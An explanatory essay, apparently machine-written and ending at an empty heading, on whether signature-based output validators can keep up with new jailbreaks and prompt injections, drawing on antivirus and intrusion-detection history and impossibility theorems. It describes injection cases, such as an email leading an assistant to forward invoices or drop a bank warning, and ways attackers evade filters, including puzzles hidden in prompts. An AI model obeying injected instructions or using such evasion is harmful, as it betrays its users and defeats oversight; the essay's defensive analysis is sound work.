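# Can output validators that recognise attack signatures keep pace with new attacks on AI systems?

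## What does an output validator check, and what is an attack signature?

An output validator checks what an AI system has produced before it reaches a user or another program. If the output fails, the application blocks it, replaces it or asks a person to confirm it. Developers put validators around large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because training does not reliably stop a model from writing something its developer forbids or taking an action its user never wanted. Antivirus programs and network monitors have run similar checks for decades. Many of them use attack signatures, which are patterns taken from known attacks and used to recognise those attacks when they recur. A validator for an AI system can use signatures too, but it does not have to, and the difference matters a great deal when an attack is new.

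### From request to action

Suppose someone types a question into a company's support assistant. The application puts the developer's instructions (the system prompt) before the question and often adds material that it fetches at that moment, such as web pages, files or emails. The model receives all of this as one stretch of text and produces more text. A simple chatbot shows that text on the screen, but other applications pass it to software. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), describes outputs that fill in part of a web page or form a command that runs with no human supervision. An agent is a system that passes the model's output to software in a loop. The model's text names a tool and the values to give it, such as a calendar function and a date. The program then runs the tool and returns the result to the model as material for the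 next step.

An output validator checks what a model produces before it reaches a screen or a tool. In an agent, it has to run at every step, since each tool call is an output. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a review of "guardrails", or external checks on a model, sorts them by whether they act before the model runs, while it runs or after it has answered. It describes each check as a function that takes some content and returns "allow" or "block", with a stock refusal replacing whatever is blocked. An attack then has to get past both the model's own safety training and the check. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a software library for developers, wraps the ordinary connection to a model so that such checks run automatically on every call.

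### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an attempt by a user to make a model produce what its developer forbids. The user usually wants the output itself, such as instructions for making a weapon. Some jailbreaks work for only one question. A universal jailbreak defeats a model's safeguards across most forbidden questions, which makes it far more useful to whoever finds it. Wang and colleagues point out that a jailbreak is meant to produce a harmful output, so a validator should have something harmful to find, however strange the prompt.

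In prompt injection, the attacker is someone other than the user, and the user is often the victim. The attacker places instructions in material that the AI system will read, meant to turn it against its user (NIST calls this "indirect" prompt injection). *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where one CV contains a hidden line telling the model to approve the candidate. A language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data, because it predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. The system also approves good candidates every day, so a validator that looks only at the text of the approval may find nothing wrong with it.

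### The main kinds of validator

The simplest validators search for fixed text patterns, such as listed words or regular expressions, which are formulas that describe the form of a piece of text, like a phone number. Wang and colleagues say these validators take little compute and are easy to inspect, but miss jailbreaks that depart from the listed patterns. The software company Red Hat recommends such filters for passwords, other secrets and personal data.

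A format check tests structure. For example, the developer might require a reply to consist of a date, a number from 1 to 5 and one of four department names, and reject anything else. This leaves little room for stray text, but an incorrect number within the range still passes. Validators can check actions in a similar way, by comparing each proposed web address, function or recipient with a list before the program acts on it. Red Hat places this check at the moment of execution, so the model can only propose actions.

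Trained classifiers are statistical models that learn from labelled examples. They give each text a score, and the application blocks the text if the score is above a threshold the operator picks. Some classifiers take the text itself as input, while others, called probes, use the numbers the main model computes as it processes the text.

The most elaborate kind of validator uses a second language model as a judge. In OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, the judge compares every proposed tool call with the user's goal before the call runs. If a user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the assistant tries both to look up the weather and to wire $1,000 to an unknown recipient, the judge flags the transfer. It is supposed to ignore actions that are merely clumsy. The judge takes a median of about 1.5 seconds with the default model and nearly 6 with the slowest that OpenAI tested. A judge is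 also sensitive to how its instructions are worded. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, gave one model four differently worded judging prompts, and it flagged between 11% and 93% of injections, depending on the prompt. The prompt that reached 93% also flagged 18.9% of the harmless texts.

### Three things a check can recognise

The same mechanism can check for different things. A text pattern, for example, might match a phrase copied from a recent jailbreak, the format of a credit card number, or the only format in which a reply is acceptable. The code is nearly the same in all three cases, but only the copied phrase depends on somebody having seen the attack.

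That phrase is a signature in the strict sense: it recognises the form of a known attack. NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, which dates from 2007 and covers network security, defines a signature as "a pattern that corresponds to a known threat". Its example is an email with the subject "Free pictures!" and an attachment named "freepics.exe". Rename the file "freepics2.exe" and the signature no longer matches, though the program inside is unchanged. (The guide uses the word a little loosely. Another of its examples is an attempt to log in remotely as "root", the administrator's account, which is on the list because an organisation's policy forbids it.)

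The credit card pattern detects harm in the output, whatever caused it. Similarly, a validator that finds a live password in a reply can block the reply whether a jailbreak, an injection or a mistake put it there. This works only if somebody has defined the harm in advance and the harm is visible in the output.

Enforcing a required format is a conformity check. The developer describes acceptable outputs, and the validator rejects everything else, including attacks nobody has imagined. Anomaly detection instead uses software that learns what usually happens and flags departures from it. OpenAI's weather example is mostly a conformity check, since the judge compares an action with a request, but it relies on a model's interpretation of what the user wanted, which can be wrong.

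### A worked case: the email assistant

A user might ask an assistant that can summarise email and send messages for a summary of the overnight mail. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction for the assistant to forward recent invoices to an outside address. If the model follows it, it produces both a summary and a proposed call to the send function.

A denylist blocks what it lists and permits the rest. In this application, it might hold addresses from earlier incidents, web domains that other organisations have reported, and phrases from past injections. The validator compares the outgoing message with each entry and blocks the message if, for example, the attacker has reused a listed address. If the attacker uses a new account and new wording, nothing matches and the invoices go out.

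An allowlist permits what it lists and blocks the rest. The developer might decide that the assistant can only read mail while summarising, that replies can go only to people already in the conversation, and that summaries can link only to the company's own site. The send call breaks the first rule, so the allowlist blocks it without anyone having to know the address beforehand.

The allowlist would also stop the assistant from writing to a user's new accountant, unless the application lets the user confirm the address by hand. And rules about recipients and links don't check what the summary says. If the stranger's message led the model to leave out a warning from the bank, the summary would still satisfy every rule on the list. A harm check on outgoing messages, such as one that stops any message containing an account number, would pass it too. NIST reports that researchers have used injections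 to make systems suppress information and summarise sources wrongly.

### Why a trained classifier is partly a signature

It is harder to say whether a trained classifier recognises signatures, because nobody writes down a pattern for it. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until it separates the attacks in its examples from the harmless texts. It can then flag wordings that appear in none of those examples, though how far this ability extends has to be tested.

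*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) trained a small language model as a classifier on synthetic injections assembled from templates. Once the training included some examples of two attack types, the classifier detected every test attack of those types built from other templates, which a strict signature could not have done. But it detected fewer than half of the injections from a public collection written by people. A rival classifier trained on another part of that collection detected 98.3%.

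Fomin ran a larger version of this comparison with 18 collections and about 105,000 texts, training probes on all but one collection and testing them on the one left out. Performance was measured by AUC, where 1 means that every attack scores above every harmless text and 0.5 is chance. For probes on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, AUC was 0.996 when training and test texts came from the same collections and 0.912 when they did not. Accuracy fell from 99.5% to 79.4% on one collection but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. The probes may be learning features of each collection, such as its formatting, along with the attacks in it. A separate classifier identified which collection a text came from 96.6% of the time, so the texts do contain such cues. Fomin does not conclude that they caused the gap, because removing the 14 features that looked most like such shortcuts hardly changed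 the score.

These classifiers read a model's input. An output classifier also learns from collected examples, so it seems reasonable to expect the same weakness. It works like an inexact signature that matches its examples and outputs similar to them, but nobody knows in advance how similar an output has to be.

### Detection, false alarms and new attacks

A figure like 98.3% is a detection rate, the share of attacks that a check flags. It means little without the false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that the check also flags, since a validator that blocked everything would detect every attack. When Fomin ran a detector from deepset, the company behind that public collection, on the 18 collections, it flagged 99.8% of attacks but also 82.4% of harmless texts, a false alarm rate too high for deployment. A detector from another company, ProtectAI, had a false alarm rate of 4.2% but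 caught only 8% of indirect injections. According to NIST's 2007 guide, reducing one kind of error increases the other in most cases.

OpenAI reports that its default judge has a detection rate of 98.6% at a false alarm rate of 1%. The test used 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of them containing a bad action. OpenAI's published example is blatant, with an assistant looking up bank accounts while scheduling a meeting. A harder case would be a harmless summary of a newsletter about AI security, which a crude filter would block because the newsletter is full of the vocabulary of attacks. *CourtGuard* (2025), a study of another detector, therefore included harmless prompts with trigger words in its tests, along with 5,000 attacks sampled from a contest to subvert an email assistant.

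An attack is novel to a defence if none of the defence's rules or training examples were derived from it. An attack that has circulated for a year is therefore still novel to a validator that nobody has updated. An adaptive attacker knows or probes the defence and changes the attack to get past it. How much the attacker can learn depends on access. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 272 studies of prompt security, distinguishes attackers who can only send inputs and read outputs from those who also see some internal signals, such as probabilities, and those who hold the model's parameters. Novelty and adaptation need separate tests. The texts that Fomin held out were new to the classifier, but nobody had written them to beat it, and Fomin warns that a classifier that scores well on that test may still fail against someone trying to evade it.

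### What "keeping pace" could mean

In the most demanding sense, a validator keeps pace if it catches a new attack the first time anyone uses it. The measure is the detection rate on new attacks, at a false alarm rate users will tolerate. Strict signatures fail this test almost by definition, because someone has to observe an attack before anyone can write a pattern for it. Checks on whether an output is harmful or an action is permitted might catch a new attack on first use.

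On a looser reading of "keeping pace", the first use of an attack may succeed, and what matters is how much harm follows before defenders close the gap. That harm is roughly the number of successful attacks per day, times the days until the fix, times the harm each one does. An attack that succeeds 50 times a day, wastes ten minutes of each victim's time and is fixed after two days wastes about 17 hours in total, which is a nuisance. But if a single success forwards a confidential contract to a competitor, a fix the next morning is too late for the firm. Monitoring matters more on this reading. David C recommends logging tool calls, including failed ones, because an attacker will probably need several tries to hone an attack and the failures can expose it early.

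On the last reading, a validator can miss some attacks and still succeed if finding a way past it takes more money or effort than the reward is worth. NIST lists several measures that make attacks harder, including limiting how many queries a user can make and banning the accounts of users who show malicious intent. David C likewise recommends techniques that make injection harder, and tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" it. How hard an attack needs to be depends on the reward. A sender of junk mail will give up long before someone who is after a company's bank credentials, and someone looking for a universal jailbreak can justify more effort because a single success unlocks many forbidden questions.

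## Why would signatures fall behind attackers?

The usual argument that signatures trail attackers has four premises:

1. A signature needs a sample. Nobody can write a pattern for an attack, or train a classifier on it, before someone has a copy of it.
2. One attack has many equivalent forms. An attacker can change how an attack looks without changing what it does.
3. The attacker can test an attack against the check before striking.
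4. The defender cannot widen the rule to cover every form without blocking honest use as well.

If all four premises are true, the defender sees each form of an attack only after somebody has used it, and by then the attacker can have another ready that has already passed the check. The argument predates language models and grew out of work on computer viruses and network attacks, so some of its premises apply better than others to the outputs of an AI system.

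### How well the premises hold

For a while, needing a sample of an attack to make a signature did defenders little harm. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) noted that all copies of a given worm (a program that spreads itself across a network) carried nearly the same content, so systems that derived signatures automatically were highly successful. But attackers did not yet have a reason to adapt, and wide deployment of these systems would give them one. Junk email had followed the same pattern, often containing plain sales pitches until automatic filters became common.

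In *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), Cohen pointed out that a virus writer can produce a very large number of working variations on a virus. Natural language gives attackers even more room. A program in a formal language such as Python has a strict grammar, so a filter can at least find the code. According to *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), an article from Austria's computer emergency response team, CERT.at, almost any English text can be an instruction to a language model, so a filter on incoming text has no fixed form to look for. This is less of a problem for outputs. A tool call has to follow a format that the tool accepts, so a validator that checks the call is again dealing with a formal language.

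Some attacks also contain parts they need in order to work. *Polygraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song) describes a system that builds each signature from several separate fragments, and these signatures matched worms that varied their content on every infection attempt. However, *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (Venkataraman, Blum and Song, 2008) studies signatures of this kind, which flag a file only if every fragment is present. It proves that, under common assumptions, any system that learns signatures by extracting patterns must make a certain minimum number of mistakes against an adversary. The result extends to more complex patterns, such as regular expressions.

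Testing in advance is easiest for an attacker who has a copy of the defence. As Vigna, Robertson and Balzarotti (2004), in *Testing Network-based Intrusion Detection Signatures Using Mutant Exploits*, observed, anyone who can read the rules of a network monitor can search them for blind spots, though few vendors let anybody see theirs. An attacker without a copy has to probe the live system. Suppose a validator catches 99% of an attack's variants, and each variant has an independent 1% chance of getting through. Then 300 attempts give the attacker a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. In private, the failures cost only computing time. Against a live service, they may get the attacker's account banned. (Real variants resemble one another, so their chances are not independent and the number of attempts could be much higher or lower.)

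How far a defender can widen a rule depends on what else the rule would match. Vigna and colleagues warned that a signature abstract enough to cover every variation of an attack may also flag normal activity. Very short patterns are an extreme case. Spinellis, a computer scientist at the Athens University of Economics and Business, estimated that an 18-gigabyte disk full of music files is likely to contain any given four-byte pattern by chance, because there are about 4.3 billion such patterns and some 18 billion places where one could start. In other applications, a wide rule blocks nothing legitimate. If a company's assistant should never send money, for example, its validator can block every payment.

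### What the argument rules out

The argument shows only that strict signatures can't keep pace in the most demanding sense, which is catching a new attack on its first use. It doesn't apply to allowlists or checks for live passwords, because its first premise isn't true of them.

The looser readings of "keep pace" remain open. The premises contain no times or amounts, so we cannot tell from them how much harm attackers do before a fix or whether an attack is worthwhile for the attacker. We know that other forms of an attack exist and that attackers can test them, but not how much work it takes to find one that gets through and still does what the attacker wants.

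A defender might avoid the argument with a check that recognises what an attack does, however it looks. Several results from computer science limit what such a check can do, though each rests on assumptions that a real validator may not meet.

### Cohen's proof about viruses

Cohen defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Suppose somebody writes a checker that always finishes and correctly determines whether any given program is a virus. Somebody could then write a program that contains the checker, runs it on the program's own code, and infects other programs only if the answer is "not a virus". The checker's answer would be wrong either way, so no such checker can exist. Computer scientists call a question like this undecidable, meaning that no procedure answers it correctly in every case. A review by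 Selcuk, Orhan and Batur lists other undecidable questions about malicious software, including whether a sample matches a given set of templates.

Cohen doubted that watching a program's behaviour would avoid the problem, because a virus uses the same system services as legitimate software. A compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, fits the definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself.

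The proof assumes that the checker must never raise a false alarm or miss a virus, on any program. Virus scanners don't need to be nearly that reliable. If a scanner wrongly flags Cohen's contradictory program, no honest user is harmed, because the program was written only to defeat the scanner. Cohen suggested that defenders might accept some false alarms and misses in order to detect a large number of viruses. For any particular virus, Cohen wrote, there is a scheme that detects it, but some other virus can circumvent that scheme. The outcome might be a balance in which each virus can damage only part of a system and each defence stops only some viruses.

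Spinellis studied the easier problem of recognising one known virus of limited length that changes its form as it spreads. The virus in the proof carries a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false. Each generation tries the next combination of values and records whether any combination so far has satisfied the formula. To decide whether a file could be a descendant of this virus, a detector has to determine whether the formula can be satisfied. That problem is NP-complete. No known method solves every case quickly, and a method that did would also solve many other hard problems quickly. A formula with just 50 variables has about a million billion combinations.

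Most of the difficulty came from requiring the scanner to be perfect. In the same paper, Spinellis noted that a scanner could ignore the puzzle and flag every file that contains the virus's copying code. It would run quickly but would sometimes flag a file that the virus could never have produced, which Spinellis thought users would probably tolerate.

### Counting the disguises

Song, Locasto and colleagues (2007), in *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode*, tried to measure how many forms one kind of attack can take. Shellcode is a small program that an attacker injects into a running application through a flaw. Polymorphic shellcode looks different each time because most of it is encrypted. Only a short decoder, typically 30 to 50 bytes long, has to be in a form that the machine can run directly. The decoder can vary least, so a signature should be most likely to work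 there.

Song and colleagues wrote a search program that altered known decoders and ran each new 10-byte sequence in an emulator (a simulated computer). The program kept the sequences that rewrote nearby memory, as decoders do. After several weeks it had found about two million different sequences, with no sign of running out. The sequences had little in common that a statistical model could use, because their byte values were spread widely over the whole possible range. For 30-byte decoders, the researchers estimated that a defender might need on the order of 2^240 signatures, a number with 73 digits. They concluded that defenders would do better to model normal content than to model attacks.

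This is an extrapolation, not a proof. Two million is a tiny sample of the 2^80 possible 10-byte sequences, and 2^240 is the number of all 30-byte strings, most of which probably do nothing useful. The test for 10-byte sequences was also looser than the requirements for a complete decoder. Attackers also do not necessarily vary their decoders as much as they could. Of six popular tools for disguising shellcode that the team examined, two always left large fixed fragments in the decoder, which a signature could match.

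The experiment suggests a way round the problem. The search program recognised decoders by running them, whatever their bytes looked like, and a defender can do the same. *Network-Level Polymorphic Shellcode Detection Using Emulation*, by Polychronakis, Anagnostakis and Markatos, describes a network traffic detector that works this way. Markatos later reported that it had detected about 1.2 million attacks in three national research networks and a Greek educational network between April 2007 and October 2008. This count does not give a detection rate, but it does show that disguising the bytes was not enough to hide the behaviour. For an AI agent, the equivalent is to check what a tool call would do, such as which account a payment would reach, and to pay less attention to the wording that led to it.

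### Is it easier to detect an attack than to withstand it?

In one well-defined setting, a validator's job of noticing that something is wrong is not much easier than producing the right answer. Tramèr (2021) showed this in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* for classification with adversarial examples, such as images that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. A detector, in Tramèr's sense, is a classifier that can also refuse to answer. It is robust up to some distance if it labels the original image correctly and, for every altered image within that distance, either gives the right label or refuses.

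Tramèr proved that anyone with a detector robust up to a given distance can construct a classifier that never refuses and is robust up to half that distance. Suppose the detector is robust up to 8 units and an attacker has moved a picture of a cat by 4. If the detector labels the altered picture, the classifier uses that label. If the detector refuses, the classifier searches all the images within 4 units of the altered one until it finds one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. The search always succeeds because the original picture is within range and the detector accepts it. Any image the classifier uses is at most 4 + 4 = 8 units from the original, and within that distance the detector either answers "cat" or refuses, so the label must be "cat". For the same reason, a code that can detect two errors in a message can correct one. Tramèr also proved the converse, that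 a robust classifier yields a robust detector at twice the distance.

Nobody could use this classifier in practice because the search would take too long. But the evidence suggested that robust classifiers were limited by a lack of data rather than computing power, and the construction needs no extra data. A very robust detector would therefore imply a very robust classifier, which researchers had tried and failed to build for years. Of the 14 published detectors Tramèr checked, 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time, and re-evaluations broke many of these defences completely.

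The theorem does not apply directly to output validators, because it requires a measure of distance and a limit on how far the attacker can move, whereas a jailbreak prompt can be any text. It also has little bearing on a check such as an allowlist of email addresses, which does not have to recognise disguised attacks. For trained classifiers, though, it is a good reason to be suspicious of a near-perfect detection rate that nobody has tested against an adaptive attacker.

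### Judging an output by its meaning

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives two arguments that a validator that judges an output by its meaning rather than its words cannot be reliable in every case.

One argument extends Cohen's reasoning to the programs that language models write. It uses Rice's theorem, by which no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, a program might run another program and delete the user's files once that program finishes. It does harm only if the other program finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell in every case whether a program will finish. A validator that always recognised harmful code would be such a procedure.

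Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and produce outputs of limited length. Glukhov and colleagues therefore proved another result for outputs of limited length. They assume that a model can apply any reversible transformation to its output when a user asks for it, that the user may know how to reverse it, and that the validator does not know which transformation it is. They also assume that a transformed version of a forbidden output is itself forbidden if the user can recover the original. For any output the validator would permit, some reversible transformation turns a forbidden output into exactly that one. The permitted output might be a forbidden one in disguise, so the validator has to forbid it too. A consistent policy must therefore forbid everything or permit everything.

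The argument depends mostly on the step from "might be forbidden" to "must be forbidden". A validator can instead judge by what is likely, and text that reads as a soup recipe is very probably just that. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge other practical limits, since models make mistakes when they transform text and attackers often do not know which outputs a validator permits. The result also applies much better to jailbreaks than to prompt injection. Someone who wants forbidden text can decode it themselves, but a payment system cannot act on a disguised account number unless it was built to reverse the disguise.

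Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, call a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. For a model that can produce any text of any length, they proved that an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some procedure can always tell whether a text is forbidden. Any such procedure can serve as the guard. Conversely, anyone with an exact guard can tell whether a text is forbidden by finding a prompt that could produce it and running the guard on the pair. When a policy is undecidable, a guard that lets nothing forbidden through must also block infinitely many permitted outputs.

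Many useful policies are decidable, such as a ban on listed phrases. A rule that a running program may not perform certain listed actions is also decidable, provided that a monitor can check each action before it happens and block it. The monitor does not have to predict the program's behaviour from its code, because it can wait until the program attempts an action. Waiting does not help if the harm lies in the content of a text, because the monitor then has to judge the text before delivering it.

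A fixed limit on text length makes any policy decidable in principle, because a finite list could contain every forbidden text, but there is no general method for compiling such lists. The theorem of Glukhov and colleagues about limited outputs only seems to contradict this, because they define a policy in terms of what the recipient can decode, whereas Amer and colleagues define it as a fixed set of texts.

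An exact check is also limited by the policy it enforces. A ban on listed phrases, for example, misses paraphrases even when it is enforced perfectly. Glukhov and colleagues describe a stricter option, in which the system can return only outputs from a pre-approved set. This keeps unexpected outputs from reaching users but makes the model much less useful.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

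Even where a perfect check exists in principle, it may take too long to run. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that see a model's prompts and outputs but not its internal workings. Its main theorem is about filtering prompts, and it assumes that the filter runs significantly faster than the model it guards and that time-lock puzzles exist. Anyone can make such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a set amount of computation that running more computers in parallel cannot speed up. Cryptographers have plausible candidates for these puzzles but have not proved them secure.

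Suppose the model can spend ten seconds on a prompt and the filter only one. An attacker locks a forbidden request inside a puzzle that takes five seconds to solve, and the locked puzzle looks like a string of random digits. Ordinary writing involves many arbitrary choices between equally good wordings. In the proof, the digits determine those choices, so the finished prompt reads like any other. The model has time to recover the digits, solve the puzzle and answer the request, but one second is too short for the filter to detect that the digits are not random.

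The theorem shows that some model would behave like this, not that any existing model does. The model in the proof is designed to find and solve puzzles, and Ball and colleagues concede that this may seem contrived, but answer that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have become real ones before. They cite a flaw in contracts on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, that thieves used in 2016 to steal over $60 million.

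A developer can remove the main assumption by giving the filter as much computing power as the model. This costs money and slows replies, so most developers do not do it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues note in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), a later version of their paper, that Meta's filter Llama Guard 4 has around 12 billion parameters and that models such as GPT-5 are significantly larger. In 2025 they also objected that a filter as powerful as the model would itself need aligning, and that a developer could use such a filter in place of the model. That objection seems too strong for prompt injection. A second copy of the model could be a useful judge if it saw only the user's request and the proposed action, and never the material in which the attacker had hidden instructions.

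Two variants of the prompt theorem hold against any filter that runs in a practical amount of time, so giving the filter equal computing power does not defeat them. But both variants require the model to hold a secret key that unlocks the attacker's prompts, so somebody must have prepared the model for the attack.

It also doesn't answer the theorem about output filters, which holds even when the filter runs for longer than the model. The theorem assumes that the harm in an output depends on a measure that neither the model nor the filter can consult, such as the output's consequences years later. The proof hides a puzzle in the output that any practical filter would take far too long to solve, and defines the output as harmful according to what the puzzle contains, so no practical filter can tell harmful outputs from harmless ones. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business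 plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. A validator could easily pass such a plan. But they also concede that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise, and a message to an address outside an allowlist is such a case.

### Worst cases and real attackers

These theorems concern whether a check can withstand the worst possible case, not how often real attackers succeed. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans (2017) accepts that the problem is unsolvable in theory but adds that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless", because defenders can aim for solutions that work well in practice.

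Amer and colleagues make this point precise. For any model, some finite set of outputs covers 99.9% of what it produces in ordinary use. A guard that passes only the permitted outputs in that set lets nothing forbidden through and wrongly blocks fewer than one output in a thousand. This holds even when the policy is undecidable. There is no general method for building such guards, but their existence means that undecidability alone does not set a minimum average error rate.

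A low average error rate does not rule out large losses, however, when an attacker chooses the inputs. Amer and colleagues write α for the share of uses that are hostile, σ for the chance that a hostile use gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ for the least harm that such an output does. The expected loss per use is then at least α × σ × λ, however rarely the guard errs in ordinary use. If one use in 10,000 is hostile, one hostile use in 100 succeeds, and each success costs at least $1 million, the expected loss is at least $1 per use, or $1 million a day for a service with a million daily uses. Researchers have to measure σ because it depends on the validator and the attacker, and the theorems do not give its value.

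## How did signatures fare in antivirus and network security?

Antivirus software and network monitoring tools have long used signatures, and researchers have measured how often signatures miss new attacks and for how long. Most of these measurements are from 2004 to 2018. They concern malicious programs and network traffic, which are easier to describe precisely than a harmful paragraph of English, so signatures for harmful text could well do worse.

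### Ten antivirus products and a year of malware

In *CloudAV*, Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian (2008) tested ten antivirus products on 7,220 malicious programs. A security company had collected the programs from November 2006 to November 2007, using decoy computers, spam traps and software that visits websites in search of infections. The researchers updated every product the day after collection ended and did not update the signatures again, so vendors had had up to a year to respond to the oldest programs but only a few days for the newest.

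| Product | Up to 3 months old | Up to 1 month old | Up to 1 week old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 89.2% | 84.0% | 78.5% |
| BitDefender | 83.9% | 79.7% | 78.5% |
| Trend Micro | 79.4% | 74.6% | 75.3% |
| AVG | 83.8% | 78.6% | 72.2% |
| F-Secure | 80.9% | 74.4% | 60.3% |
| McAfee | 70.5% | 56.7% | 53.9% |
| ClamAV | 57.5% | 48.8% | 46.8% |
| F-Prot | 70.4% | 49.6% | 46.0% |
| Symantec | 60.8% | 38.8% | 45.2% |
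| Avast | 62.7% | 45.8% | 39.6% |
| Average of the ten | 73.9% | 63.1% | 59.6% |
| All ten together | 96.7% | 95.0% | 94.4% |

Every product did worse on programs from the last month than on those from the last three months. The collection grew by only about 20 programs a day, so the last column is probably based on fewer than 200 programs, and small differences in it mean little. But the overall decline is large. A single product detected an average of 83% of the year's programs (the paper also gives this as 82%) but only 52% of those a day old.

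The detection rate for novel attacks on first use could have been even lower than 52%. A vendor might have obtained a copy of a program and written a signature for it within the day, and the collection may not have picked up each program on its first day of use.

To find out how long antivirus vendors took to catch up, Oberheide and colleagues examined a year of weekly signature files from McAfee. On average, McAfee's signatures first detected a program 48 days after it entered the collection. This average covers only the 5,147 programs McAfee eventually detected. The other 2,073 (29%) still had no signature when the archive ended, so the average delay for all the programs was probably longer.

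Running all ten products together raised the detection rate for the full year from 83% to 98%, and for day-old programs from 52% to 88%. The first few products provided most of the gain. On programs up to a week old, two products detected 77.6% on average and three detected 84.8%, while going from nine to ten added less than half a percentage point. These figures count a program as detected if any one product flags it, so false alarms from all ten also add up. An attacker who finds a weakness that the products share can still get past them all.

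The researchers also built a working system, which kept a copy of every program it scanned and a record of the computers that had run it. When a vendor issued new signatures, the system could rescan the old copies and identify computers that an attack had already reached. Rescanning shortens the time an infection goes unnoticed, though it doesn't prevent the first infection. The operator of an AI agent could do something similar by keeping a log of tool calls and rechecking it whenever the validator gets new rules.

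### An old rule set against new attacks

A more direct way to test signatures on new attacks is to use rules that are older than the attacks. *Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks* (Holm, 2014) did this with Snort, a popular network monitor that compares traffic with written rules. Holm ran 356 severe attacks against Snort with an old official rule set. The rule writers could have known about 173 of the attacks, and Snort detected 54% of these. It detected 17% of the other 183, which were newer than the rules.

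Signatures detected 17% of the new attacks, although people often claim they cannot detect any. However, some of the rules that caught these attacks were prone to false alarms or easy to evade. After examining these problems, Holm conservatively estimated the detection rate at 8.2%, or about 15 of the 183 attacks.

Snort also missed almost half of the known attacks, so novelty was not the only reason for its misses. A signature system can miss a known attack because the rule is too narrow, because the operator has turned it off, or because nobody wrote one. A validator for an AI system can fail in the same ways and miss old jailbreaks as well as new ones.

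Esler (2013), an employee of Sourcefire, the company that maintained Snort, described the same effect in a message to the Snort mailing list. Esler wrote that the rule writers "quite often" came across newly found flaws that an existing rule already covered, so they only had to add a reference to that rule. Esler gave no figures, and a vendor has an interest in saying this, but Holm's test suggests it does happen for a minority of attacks.

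### Rules that describe the flaw

Some of the new attacks in Holm's test requested files or commands that existing rules already marked as sensitive. A rule can also describe the software flaw that an attack exploits, and so cover every attack on that flaw, including those nobody has written yet.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2004) built a system of such filters at Microsoft, described in *Shield*. One was for the flaw behind Slammer, a worm that attacked Microsoft's database software. The software reserved a fixed amount of space for a certain type of message and did not check that the message would fit. The filter blocks any message of that type that is longer than the legal limit. An attacker can change everything else about the message, but it must exceed the limit to trigger the flaw. A defender who knows about the flaw can write the filter without a sample of an attack, so the filter can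 be in place before the first attack.

This worked well for some flaws and badly for others. Wang, Guo and colleagues reviewed all 49 security bulletins that Microsoft published in 2003. Twelve described server programs that could receive more data than they had room for. These were the only flaws that a worm could have exploited, and all twelve were easy to write filters for. Another 24 required some action by the user, such as visiting a malicious website, and were usually hard to filter. Many of these were flaws in web browsers. Web pages can contain scripts, which are small programs, and scripting languages are so flexible that a filter would probably have to run each script in a simulation to tell whether it was an attack.

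The filters seemed to cause few false alarms. When the team ran the vendor's 36 test cases for the database protocol through the Slammer filter, the filter blocked no legitimate requests. But attackers can learn what a flaw is from a filter that describes it precisely. The researchers acknowledged that distributing filters would be even more of a race against attackers than distributing ordinary software updates, which attackers must first analyse to work out what changed.

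Brumley, Newsome and colleagues (2006), in *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures*, tried to produce such rules automatically from a single sample of an attack. They started with an exact definition. Let P be a program and c a condition that marks unsafe behaviour, such as writing outside the memory that the program has reserved. Write T(P, x) for the sequence of steps that the program takes on an input x. The flaw then corresponds to a set of inputs:

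L(P, c) = {x : T(P, x) satisfies c}

A perfect signature matches every input in this set and no others. In one example, a small program accepts a request that begins with G or g and copies the web address that follows into a space for four characters. The set therefore contains every such request whose address has five or more characters, whatever those characters are.

For real programs, a perfect signature is usually impractical. A defender can always get one by simulating the whole program, but the simulation may never finish. Regular expressions are fast, but they cannot perform some simple checks, such as whether one number in a message is smaller than another. Brumley and colleagues proposed a compromise, a list of logical conditions. Checking the list always finishes, but it covers only a limited number of passes through each loop in the program. They generally accepted some misses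 to avoid false alarms.

Their system produced a signature for a flaw in a web server in a little over a second. Another signature, for a flaw in a widely used program that looks up internet addresses, raised no false alarms on a million genuine requests. However, each of these signatures covered only the route that the sample attack had taken through the program to the flaw. The team could cover every route only in small examples, because the real programs were too large for their prototype.

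Both systems depend on a precise limit that every successful attack has to break. Some programming languages enforce such limits themselves, which removes this kind of flaw. An AI agent's tools can have similar limits. For example, a validator can stop a payment function from receiving an account number that came from an email, however the email is worded, if the system records where each value came from. But the text that a language model reads has no such limit, so a jailbreak is more like the browser scripts that defeated *Shield* than like the Slammer worm.

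### How long the gap lasted

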